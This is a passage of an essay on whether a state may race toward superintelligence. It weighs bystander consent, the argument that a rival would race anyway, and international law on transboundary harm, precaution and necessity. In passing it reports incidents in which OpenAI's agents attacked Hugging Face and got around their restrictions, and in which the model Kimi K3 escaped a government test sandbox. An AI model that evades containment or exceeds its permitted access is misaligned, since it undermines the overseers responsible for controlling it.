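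Individuals don't each need a veto over a risk imposed on everyone. *Can solar geoengineering be democratically governed?*, published by C2G, notes that democracies expect citizens to comply with collective decisions and don't let them opt out. Horton, Reynolds and colleagues (2018) likewise reject the claim that a technology nobody can escape is incompatible with democracy, in *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy*. But a citizen who loses a vote on taxes took part in it and can try to reverse the result at the next election. A Kenyan has no vote in Washington's decision to risk misaligned AI, and if that decision led to human extinction, no election could reverse it.

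Requiring everyone's consent can also be unfair to the weak. The Breakthrough Institute's *Geoengineering Justice* describes a scenario, which it admits is fanciful, in which poor countries agree to cool the planet themselves if rich countries break their promises on climate change. A rule of universal consent would let the countries that caused most of the warming block the cooling. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that the main emitters' refusal can be overridden.

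Applied to AI, this principle might let the United States override China's objections, if China really were causing the danger that racing is meant to prevent. It would not let the United States override objections from countries that are not causing that danger, such as Kenya or Bolivia. It would also weaken the United States' own right to refuse international controls, since American companies are among the main sources of misalignment risk.

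In *Who May Geoengineer II*, Patrick Taylor Smith discusses the case closest to the racing state's. He ideally wants a legitimate global body to govern solar geoengineering but thinks one is unlikely to develop, so he considers justice and delegation among geopolitical rivals. A racing state might likewise present itself as the delegate of everyone it protects, though nobody appointed it. According to Lawford-Smith, Taylor Smith has also argued that a principle of non-domination should limit even research into solar geoengineering. Racing is harder to defend than geoengineering in one respect, because geoengineering is meant to reduce a danger that everyone shares, while racing is meant to put one country ahead.

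### Future people, rivals and the state's own citizens

People who don't yet exist can't consent, so a rule requiring their agreement would forbid every decision with lasting effects. Asking what they would accept doesn't work well either. If AI causes extinction, there will be no future people to complain, and if it doesn't, many of those born will owe their existence to the way events turned out, as McMahan argued about Soviet rule. The risk could wrong future people most clearly if humanity survived under an AI it couldn't control. Theories of consent therefore can't explain why the loss of all later generations would matter, and anyone who thinks it would needs other reasons, such as Jonas's duty to preserve human life.

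Chinese citizens can still object to American racing even though their government is competing too. Maheshwari and Nyholm describe two reckless drivers who endanger each other. Perhaps neither driver can object very strongly, but their passengers can. A farmer in Sichuan had no vote on China's AI policy, and American racing exposes her to the risk of American dominance as well as misalignment. Some Chinese dissidents might welcome an American victory, but they can't consent for her.

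The case that people have consented is strongest for Americans, who elect the government that decides. A majority may normally impose some risks on a minority, as it does when it builds a motorway. But people who can vote may still have no say over a particular risk. Companies took their self-driving cars to Arizona partly to avoid stricter rules in California, and no law required anyone to consult the residents of Chandler, though they could vote in state elections. Voters also need to know what they are accepting. AI developers hold much of the evidence about their own systems, and the public rarely sees it in full.

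### Can promised benefits replace consent?

Supporters of rapid AI development often promise cures and prosperity for everyone, and such benefits matter to whether a risk is justified. But a woman dying of cancer might gladly accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction for a good chance of a cure, while a healthy man of twenty might think that a terrible trade. Because people's circumstances differ so much, nobody can accept the trade for all of them on the grounds that it is good on average.

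Benefiting people also doesn't replace getting their permission. A surgeon who removes a tumour from a sleeping patient without asking has wronged her, even if she recovers and is glad. In March 2020 a cleaner at Citigroup, Ms Carrion, said she would not have gone to work had she known she might be exposed to the coronavirus. Maheshwari and Nyholm don't think her wages cancelled her complaint, or that Mr O'Polka lost his complaint about self-driving cars because they might one day be useful to him.

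AI poses a further problem, because the benefits would arrive only if the gamble succeeded. If it failed, nobody would be left to enjoy them or to hold the state to its promise. Even if it succeeded, bystanders would depend on the generosity of a state that might by then have more power than all of them together.

A racing state could try to pay people in advance for the risk it imposes on them. In recent years the US Department of Transportation has valued preventing one death at about $13 million when it assesses safety rules. At that rate, 0.2 percentage points of risk would cost $26,000 for each person, or roughly $200 trillion for everyone outside the United States, which is more than the world produces in a year. Officials could use a lower rate for poorer countries, but they would then have to tell Kenyans that their lives were worth less. Accepting the payment would count as consent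 only if Kenya could refuse the money and be spared the risk.

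## Does it matter that a rival might take the risk anyway?

A racing state that has neither asked bystanders nor paid them has another defence. It can say that holding back wouldn't make them safer, because its rival would build the dangerous AI anyway. A gun dealer might say the same about an angry customer who could buy a pistol in the next shop. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. If we hold back, our rival will build the dangerous system.
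2. So people elsewhere face at least as much danger if we hold back as if we race.
3. We wrong people by endangering them only if we leave them in more danger than they would otherwise face.

Therefore our racing wrongs nobody.

The third premise is consistent with the idea of added risk, which compares the risk from racing with the risk there would have been otherwise. If the first two premises are true, racing adds no risk for the expected-value test to weigh against the gain in security. The argument therefore depends mostly on a prediction of what another government will do.

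### Two cases with the same race

Suppose the rival would build very powerful AI with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and we could build it first, a little more carefully, with a 15 per cent chance. Racing would then lower the risk to everyone by 5 percentage points. A woman in Nairobi could still object that nobody asked her, but she couldn't complain that we had made her less safe.

Now suppose the rival would have gone slowly if we had not raced, with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If we race and build first with a 15 per cent chance, we add 10 percentage points to the risk.

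| What the rival would do if we held back | Danger if we hold back | Danger if we race | Effect of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build anyway, carelessly | 20% | 15% | 5 points lower |
| Go slowly | 5% | 15% | 10 points higher |

Our laboratories take the same 15 per cent risk in both cases, so officials can't tell which case they are in by studying their own country's programme. They have to judge what the rival would have done. If *q* is the chance that it would have built carelessly anyway, racing changes the danger on average by

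10 − 15*q* points

Racing does not change the expected risk of catastrophe when *q* is two thirds. Officials who are less than two-thirds sure that the rival would go ahead should expect racing to make a catastrophe more likely. The gain in security could justify a small added risk. In the earlier example where China would dominate everyone, that is 1 point, so officials would need to be only 60 per cent sure that the rival would go ahead.

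Even if our AI would be less risky than the rival's, building first reduces the danger only if it stops the rival from building. If we build an AI with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, the rival still builds one with a 20 per cent risk, and the two risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if only the rival builds. Racing may also make the rival more careless. If our haste raised its risk to 25 per cent, and each side had an even chance of finishing first and stopping the other, the average risk would be 20 per cent, the same as if we had left it to the rival.

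### When an act seems to make no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this sort in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined 100 villagers, each with a bowl of 100 beans for lunch, and 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's bowl. The bandits feel guilty, so the next time each takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that tiny harms must count morally, since otherwise a group could do great harm without any member doing wrong.

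This argument answers a state or company's claim that its own contribution to the danger is too small to matter, but not the gun dealer's claim that his customer would still get a pistol if he refused to sell one.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) addresses the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but if that excused them both, nobody would have wronged him. Parfit argued that an act that makes nobody worse off can still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

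But another of Parfit's cases supports the racing state. A murderer has tricked a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. A rescuer can save another person's life, but only in a way that will also kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought the rescuer should do it. He explained the difference by blaming the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm by acting differently. Both gunmen had to act differently to save their victim, so they share the blame. In the poisoning, the murderer alone is to blame, because without the poison the rescuer would not have acted as he did.

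By this test, a racing state is like the rescuer only if it would have held back if its rival had, and more like a gunman if it wants to win regardless. Cruz's hopes for American jobs and values would be reasons to race even if China stopped. One senator's remarks don't show what a government would do, but a government that wants to be excused as a rescuer should be able to show that it would stop if its rival did. If each government would have stopped when the other did, either could have ended the race by stopping first, so neither can put all the blame on the other.

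Some people think a state should refuse to take the risk whatever its rival does. Glover discussed a line from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, in which the novelist said that lies might come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. That is admirable in a writer who risks only himself. But a government that followed this principle in the first case would leave the woman in Nairobi facing a 20 per cent danger instead of 15, and she might think the government's innocence was not worth the extra danger to her.

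### If one state may race, so may the other

Chinese officials can use the same argument. If fear that China will race permits the United States to race, fear that the United States will race permits China. Suppose each takes an independent 5 per cent gamble. The chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is

1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 9.75%

Each government can truthfully say that it added less than 5 points to a danger the other had already created, but the combined danger is nearly twice what either would have created alone. CBS News quotes Alex Capri, who teaches at the National University of Singapore, calling this a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would be safer if both held back, yet each speeds up because it fears falling victim to the other. Each state may therefore be racing only because it expects the other to race anyway.

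If one state may take the risk because a rival might, other states may too. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and leaders in any of those countries could use the same excuse. They also describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of many actors decides what happens to everyone. As the number of actors grows, it becomes easier to believe that somebody will build the system, but beating any one of them does less good.

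These gambles, like a series of releases, might not be independent. If every laboratory's methods share a hidden flaw, two 5 per cent gambles would carry a total risk close to 5 per cent, and the second state to build would add almost nothing to it. This is the best version of the excuse, but it covers only the second state, so a state racing to be first can hardly use it.

Americans often answer the symmetry objection by saying that the United States would be more careful because it is a democracy. That could be a good reason to prefer an American victory, but Chinese writers also say that their own country would be more careful. A week after Xi Jinping spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published Zhong Yan's (钟言, 2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if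 AI gets out of control?"). Zhong argued that the United States lets the market lead and pays too little attention to safety, which is very likely to send AI "off the rails", and cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as proof.

A Chinese official could therefore swap the numbers in the first case, so that China builds at a 15 per cent risk and the Americans at 20. Recent incidents don't settle who is right. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the sealed environment where Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to the Reuters report *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* in The Straits Times. A rule that only the more careful state may race would in practice let both race, since each thinks the other is careless.

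### Is China racing?

China will almost certainly go on developing AI whatever the United States does. But defenders of racing need the stronger claim that China would rush towards superintelligence, at great risk, even if the United States held back.

In his July speech Xi said that AI should be like a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. An editorial on *Qiushi*'s website, 求是网's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), explained that AI needs speed to avoid stagnation and steadiness to avoid recklessness. Zhong wrote that the answer to the risks is to govern AI faster while developing it, and certainly not to refuse to develop it. This agrees with Beijing's rejection of calls to slow down, but neither article calls for a rush to superintelligence.

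Chinese regulators began to plan for losing control of AI before the alarms of 2026. The Straits Times reports that a safety framework issued in September 2024, under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator, did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A longer version in September 2025 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 officials issued guidelines for AI agents that require developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and recommend that users keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

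In November 2026, *Qiushi* itself published an article on the dangers of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves very quickly. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the article warned that AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

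State media have also given space to people who want to go slower. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts from an interview in which the researcher Zeng Yi argued for putting safety first, under the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". The newspaper added that his views were not necessarily its own.

Official warnings are weak evidence on their own, because governments can warn about a danger while increasing it. Chinese companies are also becoming more ambitious. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) notes an October 2025 NBC News report that Alibaba had publicly embraced the goal of superintelligence, which challenged the common view that China cares only about practical uses. By November 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief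 AI scientist described recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei and Hubinger fear, as a very plain idea. Still, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take artificial general intelligence seriously but not yet superintelligence.

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that they saw in China neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. The editor of the newsletter Sinification, introducing Di's *China's AI Strategy*, also thought the leadership so far seemed to favour using AI for practical purposes. But he considered Xi's faith that AI could fix all the country's problems "no less messianic" than the American pursuit of superintelligence. These observers could be wrong, since a secret programme would be hard for them to see.

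China may also hold back only because it has to. The Council on Foreign Relations says China follows a somewhat different strategy "by choice or by necessity". If China lacks the chips to race, it might start racing as soon as it gets them. That would be a good reason to keep the chip controls Amodei supports, but not a reason for American laboratories to hurry.

This evidence makes it hard to be two-thirds sure that China would build superintelligence carelessly whatever the United States did. China's plans could change quickly if its leaders came to believe that superintelligence was close, or that the United States was about to get it. A government worried about this can watch for signs of it and prepare to respond.

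### What the two governments have said to each other

A rival that would race regardless should have little interest in agreements about control. China has shown some interest, though without offering to slow down. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which the White House did not confirm, according to CBS News. The two countries had held their first such dialogue by 24 September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). That day Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two leaders also agreed to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

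They met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included this. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, officials had still not settled the details of the September channel, meant for urgent messages about AI incidents.

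The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He said the problem with superintelligence was that "it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by NPR, called the guardrails a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. Nobody announced what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

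Neither leader has promised to slow anything down, so the talks don't show that China would hold back if the United States did. They do make it harder for American officials to say that China won't discuss the danger, and they give them a place to find out what China would accept.

### What a state that accepts the argument must still do

Even if a government is convinced that its rival would take the risk anyway, this justifies racing only while its own programme is safer than its rival's. In the first case, racing helped because it meant a 15 per cent risk instead of a 20 per cent one. If the government cuts its testing to stay ahead and its risk rises to 20 per cent, racing no longer protects anybody. Officials therefore can't defend racing by saying that Americans are more careful while also rejecting safety rules because they would slow Americans down.

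The government should also test its prediction that its rival would race anyway by offering to hold back if the rival does, with checks on both sides. Just-war theory would require something similar, since force must be a last resort, but here the offer matters because it is the best evidence that the state is like Parfit's rescuer and not one of his gunmen. If Beijing accepted, the race would be unnecessary, and if it refused a fair offer, the case for the prediction would be much stronger.

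A fair offer would have to do more than freeze the American lead. Beijing already distrusts calls for a slowdown and would probably refuse terms that kept it in second place, whether or not it meant to race. The two countries could start smaller, by letting each other's experts test their most advanced models and agreeing to pause for three months if a model evaded its controls.

The main difficulty with an agreement to limit AI is verification. Rendall and colleagues note that it is unclear whether governments could check such an agreement, or would accept the monitoring it required. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown might not be the right way to approach the Chinese government. She suggested starting with shared advice on cybersecurity and efforts to keep AI away from terrorists. These steps wouldn't slow the race, but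 they could build some of the trust that a larger agreement would need. However, a state that hasn't offered its rival an agreement can't cite the difficulty of verifying one as proof that the rival would refuse.

Some helpful steps need no agreement. No country gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues think every country has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. They note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the first case, if shared safety methods cut the rival's risk from 20 per cent to 12, holding back would be safer than racing at a 15 per cent risk. But some methods that make AI easier to control may also make it more useful to the rival. Sheehan's proposal would avoid this problem, because each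 country would reduce the dangers of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does.

Finally, a government that relies on the argument must be honest about what its rival intends. Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying over a race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare it to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated a foreign threat for their own gain. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By the end of 1961, American intelligence had found that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles and the United States was well ahead.

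Exaggerating a rival's intentions is especially harmful because only those intentions could excuse the racing state. Citizens who believe that China is rushing to superintelligence may accept a danger they would otherwise reject. Rendall and colleagues fear that Chinese leaders who hear that the United States is racing to dominate them may decide to race too. A rival that would have built slowly, at a 5 per cent risk, might then build carelessly, at 20 per cent. The officials who exaggerated would have created the danger they were using to excuse their own race.

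## What does international law say?

No treaty forbids a state from racing towards superintelligence. But customary international law binds states even without a treaty. It consists of rules that states generally follow and regard as law. One of the best-established is that a state must not let people use its territory to cause serious harm in other countries.

### The duty not to cause harm abroad

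The rule against cross-border harm goes back to a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms and forests in Washington State in the 1920s and 1930s. A private company ran the smelter, but the United States complained to Canada, and the two governments agreed to let a tribunal decide. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that injures a neighbour by fumes, when the case is serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

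In 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, applied a similar principle to a case about naval mines rather than pollution. Two British destroyers had hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors had died. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but the judges thought it must have known about them and held it responsible for giving no warning. The ruling helps bystanders in an AI race, since a misaligned AI that shut down another country's power grid would not be pollution in any ordinary sense. A racing state could still argue that the more detailed duties judges have since developed apply only to environmental harm, because most of the later cases concern the environment.

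The Court set out those duties most fully in its climate opinion of July 2025. The ICJ (2025) applied the rule to the climate, which every state affects, and rejected some governments' argument that the rule covers only harm that passes directly from one state to another. It described the duty as one of due diligence, meaning that a state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent harm but does not have to succeed. The judges consider the probability and seriousness of the harm together and expect more of a state as either rises. An added extinction risk of 0.04 percentage points, or about 3.4 million expected deaths, would surely be serious enough for the duty to apply.

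The opinion also weakens the excuse that a rival would take the risk anyway. The judges accepted that climate change results from what many states do and that any one state's share can be hard to identify, but they held that each state must still take care over its own contribution. By this reasoning, neither the United States nor China could escape its duty by pointing to the other's laboratories. However, diligence means doing what is reasonable in the circumstances, and a state in an AI race would argue that slowing down is unreasonable if its rival does not. The judges did not have to decide how far a hostile rival lowers the standard of diligence.

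### What diligence would require for AI laboratories

International law does not normally treat a private company's conduct as its government's. But a state can be responsible for failing to regulate companies with due diligence, according to *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a summary of the court's climate opinion by the law firm Hausfeld. Governments would therefore have to supervise the AI laboratories on their territory, even if they had not asked anyone to build dangerous AI.

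A diligent government would need to know what its laboratories were doing. It could require them to register their largest training runs and report incidents like those of summer 2026. The climate judges listed risk assessment among the elements of diligence. For AI, an assessment just before release would come too late, because OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions during training and testing. The government would also need independent testers and the legal power to stop a training run that looked dangerous. The judges also expect vigilant enforcement, which the White House accord of September 2026 cannot provide because it is voluntary.

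Diligence can also include notifying and consulting other states. A government that let a laboratory keep its newest model from foreign testers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1, would have to give a good reason, such as the risk of theft. In the NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, Jon Truby, a legal scholar in Singapore, argues that the duty of diligence supports a UN-backed emergency plan with agreed warning signs, shutdown measures and a single communication channel.

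How much a state must do depends on its capacity. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, would have to do far more than Kenya would if a small laboratory opened in Nairobi.

Sayapin, in *International Law for a Fragile World*, proposes a stricter duty, under which states would have to manage the risks of new technology continuously, with compulsory assessments for high-impact AI systems. He presents this as a reform, which suggests that existing law does not clearly require it.

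### Precaution and the right to life

Law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle set out in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

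The precautionary principle began in environmental law, but states have since written it into treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and the World Trade Organization's rules on food safety contain a similar idea. Druzin and his colleagues therefore regard it as a general principle that covers AI. They cite its use by small island states in 1991, when the evidence about climate change was weaker than it is now. Vanuatu's ambassador said that his country could not wait for conclusive proof, because "the proof, we fear, will kill us".

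They combine this principle with the right to life. Under Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, no state may take life arbitrarily. The UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the Covenant, expects states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats and thinks a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. Human rights treaties do not bind companies directly, so the state has to control what companies do. In cases about dangerous activities, such as running a waste site near people's homes, the European Court of Human Rights has required governments to regulate how these activities are licensed, set up, run and secured.

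Druzin and colleagues think that no aim, including national defence, could justify a loss of control that ended in extinction. That is hard to dispute, but a government that races is accepting a risk of extinction, and the argument does not show how small that risk must be for racing to be justified. Their conclusion is also narrower than a ban on racing, since they say only that states must regulate AI and leave the form of regulation open. A government that licensed its laboratories and enforced strict safety rules might meet this duty and still race, but one that refused to restrain its laboratories at all could not.

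### Objections to the argument

Druzin and his colleagues acknowledge that the legal status of precaution is contested. In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks it applies only to the environment. Lawyers also disagree about whether it obliges states to act or merely allows them to. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the ICJ held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof. A state that complained about an AI race would therefore probably still have to prove its case.

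Bystander states such as Kenya can avoid part of this dispute by arguing that due diligence already requires precautions. The climate judges included precautionary measures, where necessary, among the elements of due diligence, so these states would not have to show that precaution is a separate rule.

The Rio wording also covers only "cost-effective" measures, and a racing state could argue that slowing down fails this test because it would lose its security. Druzin and his colleagues reply that a measure is cost-effective if it is the least costly way to reach a given level of protection, whether or not its benefits exceed its costs. They note that even Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar known for criticising the precautionary principle, supports a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. But if a rival's dominance would be permanent, holding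 back may also risk a catastrophe, and Sunstein's margin of safety does not settle which catastrophe to guard against.

A more serious difficulty is that the probability of extinction is disputed. The climate judges called the risk of harm to the climate "indisputably established" and relied on decades of assessments by the UN's climate panel. There is no comparable body of evidence on the risk from AI. The European Court has sometimes required a "real and immediate risk" to life. In 1997, people living near a Swiss nuclear power station lost their case there partly because they could not show that the station put them in serious and imminent danger.

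Druzin and his colleagues think the law has become more flexible since then. In 2022 the Human Rights Committee considered whether rising seas might endanger the lives of Torres Strait Islanders in 10 to 15 years. It upheld other parts of their complaint but did not find that Australia had violated their right to life. A government may still struggle to claim that it could not foresee the danger from AI. In 2023 the White House's plan for AI research listed "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence among its long-term concerns.

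Governments also owe fewer legal duties to people abroad. The Committee thinks a state must protect people in other countries if activities on its territory threaten their lives directly and foreseeably. The United States rejects this reading, and China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it. Regional courts disagree with each other. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for serious environmental harm to people beyond its borders. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled inadmissible a claim by six young Portuguese people against 32 other countries over greenhouse gas emissions, because the claimants were outside those countries' jurisdiction.

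A woman in Nairobi would have a weak human rights claim against Washington. Kenya would have a stronger claim under the no-harm rule, because states owe that duty to one another. *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* (Sulyok 2025), an article about solar geoengineering, explains that a state can breach the duty by creating a foreseeable risk, but that no court has yet found a breach without material harm. This is the rule's main weakness, because a rule that courts enforce only after a disaster would be useless against extinction. Two dissenting judges in the pulp mills case similarly argued that prevention matters most where the harm would be irreversible.

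### Could the state plead self-defence?

A racing state that had broken one of these duties might claim self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". A rival's lead in AI is not an armed attack, and neither is a plan to use that lead one day. Some governments, including the United States, claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but the prospect of Chinese dominance is not an imminent attack.

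Building AI is not a use of force, so a state does not need the right of self-defence in Article 51 to do it. It would need to invoke self-defence only to excuse the danger to others, and the right helps little with that. Even if China attacked the United States, American self-defence would be directed at China and would not clearly excuse the United States for endangering Kenya, which had attacked nobody.

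### Could it plead necessity?

The better defence is necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking a legal duty in order to escape a grave danger. This legal defence differs from the moral idea of necessity in just-war theory. Article 25 of the rules on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, sets out its conditions. The act must be "the only way" for the state to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". It must not "seriously impair an essential interest" of the states to which it owes the duty, or "of the international community as a whole". The state cannot use the defence if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

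Racing would have trouble meeting any of the conditions. It is not the only way to prevent Chinese dominance unless chip controls, protection against theft and a verified agreement would all fail. In 1997, the ICJ considered how imminent a peril must be, after Hungary had abandoned work on a Danube dam because it feared environmental damage. The judges said a distant danger could count as imminent, but only if it was certain and inevitable. Hungary's fears did not meet this test, and neither would fears of Chinese dominance today.

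It is also hard to think of a more essential interest of the international community than human survival. The racing state's best reply is that a small risk does not seriously impair anything unless the disaster happens. That argument might work for a risk of one in a billion, but exposing everyone to a 2 per cent chance of death would seriously impair their security even if they all survived.

The final condition might rule out the defence. If American haste led China to race, the United States would have contributed to the danger it wanted to escape. The Commission's commentary requires the contribution to be substantial, so a racing state could argue that its part was minor, but this would be difficult for a government that had announced its intention to win the race.

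### The survival of a state

A racing state would find more support in the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits a state to threaten or use them. The judges concluded that doing so would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but they could not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which "the very survival of a State would be at stake". They split seven to seven, and the president cast the deciding vote, according to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*.

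Three of the seven judges who voted against the paragraph thought that it condemned nuclear weapons too weakly, so the tie did not mean that half the judges approved of the weapons. One of the three, Shahabuddeen (1996), objected in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* to leaving the extreme case open. He pointed out that if nuclear weapons were ever lawful, the rules of self-defence would probably allow them only in such a case, so the judges had left undecided the situation that mattered most.

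Defenders of racing could argue that if judges would not rule out nuclear war to save a state, they could hardly condemn taking a small risk of misalignment for the same purpose. They could also cite an earlier ruling, which governments quoted to the ICJ (1996), that international law limits a state's armaments only if the state has accepted the limit. On that view, a government that has signed no AI treaty may build whatever AI it likes.

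Critics of racing have good replies. The judges said they could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in the extreme case. They were also discussing self-defence, which requires an armed attack, and the survival of one state, whereas misaligned AI could threaten every state. A rule about how many weapons a state may own does not settle how carefully it must handle something that could kill foreigners by accident. Shahabuddeen doubted that the absence of a ban could give one state a right to act in ways that made every other state's sovereignty meaningless.

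The same opinion helps bystanders in two other ways. In it, the ICJ first declared that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states, a statement the climate judges later relied on. The ICJ also said that the right to life continues in wartime, although the law of armed conflict then determines which killings are arbitrary. The United States and China are not at war, so a racing state could not use those more permissive rules to excuse deaths from its AI.

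### Who could sue, and where?

Many states could have standing to bring a case. According to another law firm's summary, Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, states owe the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate to the whole international community. If the same is true of the duty to prevent a loss of control over AI, Kenya would not need to show that it was in more danger than anyone else. This would avoid a problem with Linus Pauling's lawsuit, which American courts dismissed partly because fallout threatened everybody.

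Finding a court would be much harder. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority, either in general or through a particular treaty. The People's Republic of China has never accepted it in general. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1985, after Nicaragua sued it for supporting armed rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. The judges ruled for Nicaragua the next year, but the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. China also has a veto, so either state could block the Council from enforcing a judgment against it.

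Human rights bodies offer little more. The United States does not let individuals bring complaints against it to the Human Rights Committee. It does allow complaints from states that accept the same procedure, including Norway, but the Committee cannot order a government to do anything. The United States is also outside the European human rights system, and it never ratified the treaty that would give the Inter-American Court power to rule against it. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, is subject to the European Court. People in London might be able to sue the British government there for failing to regulate the company, but the court's ruling in the Portuguese case would probably stop people in Nairobi from doing so.

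A claimant would also need evidence, most of which the developers hold. The climate judges said that deciding whether a particular state is responsible may raise complex questions about who caused what, and that courts must settle these case by case. If misaligned AI killed everyone, there would be no court to hear the claim.

Bystanders have two better options. One is to take countermeasures, suspending some of their own obligations to a state that has broken the law to make it comply. Norway, for example, might suspend a technology agreement with the United States. Countermeasures must be proportionate and may not involve force. A state that took them on a mistaken view of the law would itself break the law, which is a reason for caution while nobody knows whether courts would find that racing violates the no-harm rule.

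The other option is to ask the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, to request an advisory opinion on AI from the Court. Vanuatu led the campaign that produced the climate opinion. In the 1996 nuclear weapons case, the United States objected that the question was vague and abstract, but the judges answered it and said they could advise on any legal question. Advisory opinions do not bind states, though they can carry great weight. The climate opinion was only the fifth unanimous one in the Court's nearly 80 years, according to the American Society of International Law.

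An opinion on AI might not be unanimous, because the evidence is less certain and the most powerful states would probably object. But it could clarify whether the no-harm rule covers misaligned AI and whether diligence requires governments to slow down when tests reveal something dangerous. It might also influence a government that no court could compel, as the Nuclear Tests cases may have influenced France's decision to test underground.

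## Who could authorise the risk, and what have other countries and the public said?

Even a favourable opinion from the International Court of Justice would only clarify what the law allows a racing state to do. It would not give the state the right to accept a risk of extinction on behalf of the people of Kenya. To have that right, the state would need approval for the race from someone entitled to decide for everyone at risk. No existing body clearly qualifies, though several could supply part of the authority.

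### A national legislature

Congress could pass a law that limits the risk developers may take and requires them to report on it. This would give Americans a say through their representatives, which they lack when a president and a few companies decide. Members of Congress could question developers under oath and change the law if new evidence showed the risk was greater.

An ordinary majority might still not be enough to authorise the risk. Amending the US Constitution requires the support of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, partly because amendments are meant to last, and a loss of control over AI would be harder to reverse than any amendment.

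The US Congress also represents only about 4 per cent of the people at risk. China's National People's Congress claims to speak for four times as many. But the Communist Party controls who sits in that congress, which has never voted down a government bill, so its approval would add little to the government's own decision.

### An alliance of democracies

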